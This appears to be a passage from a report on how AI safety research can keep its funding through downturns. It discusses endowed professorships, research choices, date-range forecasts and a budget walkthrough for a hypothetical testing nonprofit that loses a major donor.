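Permanent university posts were among the few arrangements that kept people in AI during the winters, and they made the Canadian neural network programme cheap to run. A $5 million endowment for a professorship would provide $250,000 a year at a 5 percent payout. One hundred such posts would cost $500 million, half of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

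Posts like these protect research in all three kinds of downturn, because a tenured professor can keep working after donors, companies and politicians have lost interest. They would also need few decisions from overworked grantmakers. But hiring takes years, professors may move to another subject, and a university salary does not pay for computing power or access to the newest models. If powerful AI arrives by 2028, most of the benefit would come too late.

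Researchers can also choose problems that matter at any level of capability. A method for checking that an agent stays within its permissions is useful for today's models and may be useful for much stronger ones. So is a better understanding of how small neural networks reach their answers. Weld and Etzioni's work on agents that avoid harm made sense in 1994 because it concerned software people were already building.

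Working on problems in current AI systems has no direct cost and best protects research against a stall in capabilities, since researchers would still have systems to study and users with a reason to care. If everyone did this, however, the field would neglect dangers that appear only in stronger models. Research on control, for example, already depends on a small group of specialists. A sensible organization might keep some projects of each kind, so that it is prepared whether or not progress stops.

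Forecasts need similar care. A researcher could give dangerous AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2028, 50 percent by 2033 and 80 percent by 2050. If dangerous AI had not arrived by the end of 2033, readers would know that the researcher had thought this as likely as not, whereas a forecast of "around 2033" would look wrong.

MacArthur's exit suggests that funders can make the same mistake. The foundation chose a very ambitious goal with a single deadline, decided after about five years that grantees would miss it, and stopped paying for work it still considered valuable. An AI safety donor who plans to "solve alignment by 2030" might do the same.

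Forecasts that give a range of dates sound less urgent, so busy officials may ignore them. They also work only if people remember the range. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* covered a range of dates, but its title names a single year. There is little direct evidence that careful forecasts keep funding in place, so the main reasons to use them are that they are honest and take few resources.

### A nonprofit that loses half its income

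A hypothetical nonprofit with 30 staff tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It spends $6 million a year: $4.5 million on staff, at $150,000 each, and $1.5 million on computing, rent and other costs. One donor, whose wealth is in AI shares, gives $3 million a year but stops after a crash. The nonprofit's other $3 million of annual income continues. It has a reserve of $3 million, enough for six months of normal spending.

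Its managers have three main options. In the two that involve cuts, the organization takes three months to make the cuts and gives everyone who leaves three months' pay. It also reduces its other costs to $900,000 a year by moving to a smaller office and asking universities or companies for free computing.

| Plan | Staff after the cuts | Yearly spending | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
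| Change nothing | 30 | $6.0 million | 12 months |
| Keep most staff at 10 percent lower pay | 22 | $3.9 million | About 30 months |
| Cut spending to match income | 14 | $3.0 million | Indefinitely, with about $1.7 million left |

Changing nothing relies on the donor's shares recovering. If they don't, the nonprofit will have to dismiss more than half of its staff after a year, with no money left for severance. Cutting to 14 people immediately is the safest choice financially but the most damaging to the research.

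The middle plan is probably best. After the cuts, the nonprofit has about $1.95 million in reserve and spends $870,000 a year more than it earns, so it can keep 22 people permanently if it replaces 29 percent of the income it lost. The nuclear organizations' experience suggests that this is possible but far from certain, since only about half of the anchor grantees found any replacement money within three years.

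In the first week, managers should freeze hiring and tell staff how long the money will last. In the first month, they should ask the remaining donors to confirm their grants in writing and the departing donor to make a final payment. A year's notice from that donor would be worth $3 million, as much as the entire reserve.

Dismissing the newest people is the easiest way for a safety nonprofit to cut staff, but it would leave nobody to take over later. The nonprofit might instead keep 7 of its 8 senior researchers, 10 of its 14 junior researchers and 5 of its 8 support staff. Managers could help those who leave find posts in universities, company safety teams or government institutes, where they can keep their skills. Everyone should write up unfinished tests well enough for someone else to run them.

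The best way to cut costs depends on the kind of downturn. Researchers can accept lower pay more easily in a valuation crash, when AI companies are hiring less. If donors have lost interest but companies still pay well, the same pay cut could drive away the best researchers, and a safety nonprofit would be wiser to keep fewer people at full pay. In a capability stall, the nonprofit would have fewer new models to test, so staff could improve their methods and train the junior researchers.

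Eighteen months after the donor leaves, the nonprofit would have about $860,000 in reserve, enough for roughly one more year. If it had found no new funder by then, it should cut its staff again, to about 15 people, while it could still afford severance. If it had started with a reserve of only three months' spending, the middle plan would have lasted about nine months. Each extra three months of reserve extends the plan by about 21 months, because the reserve only has to cover a small yearly deficit.
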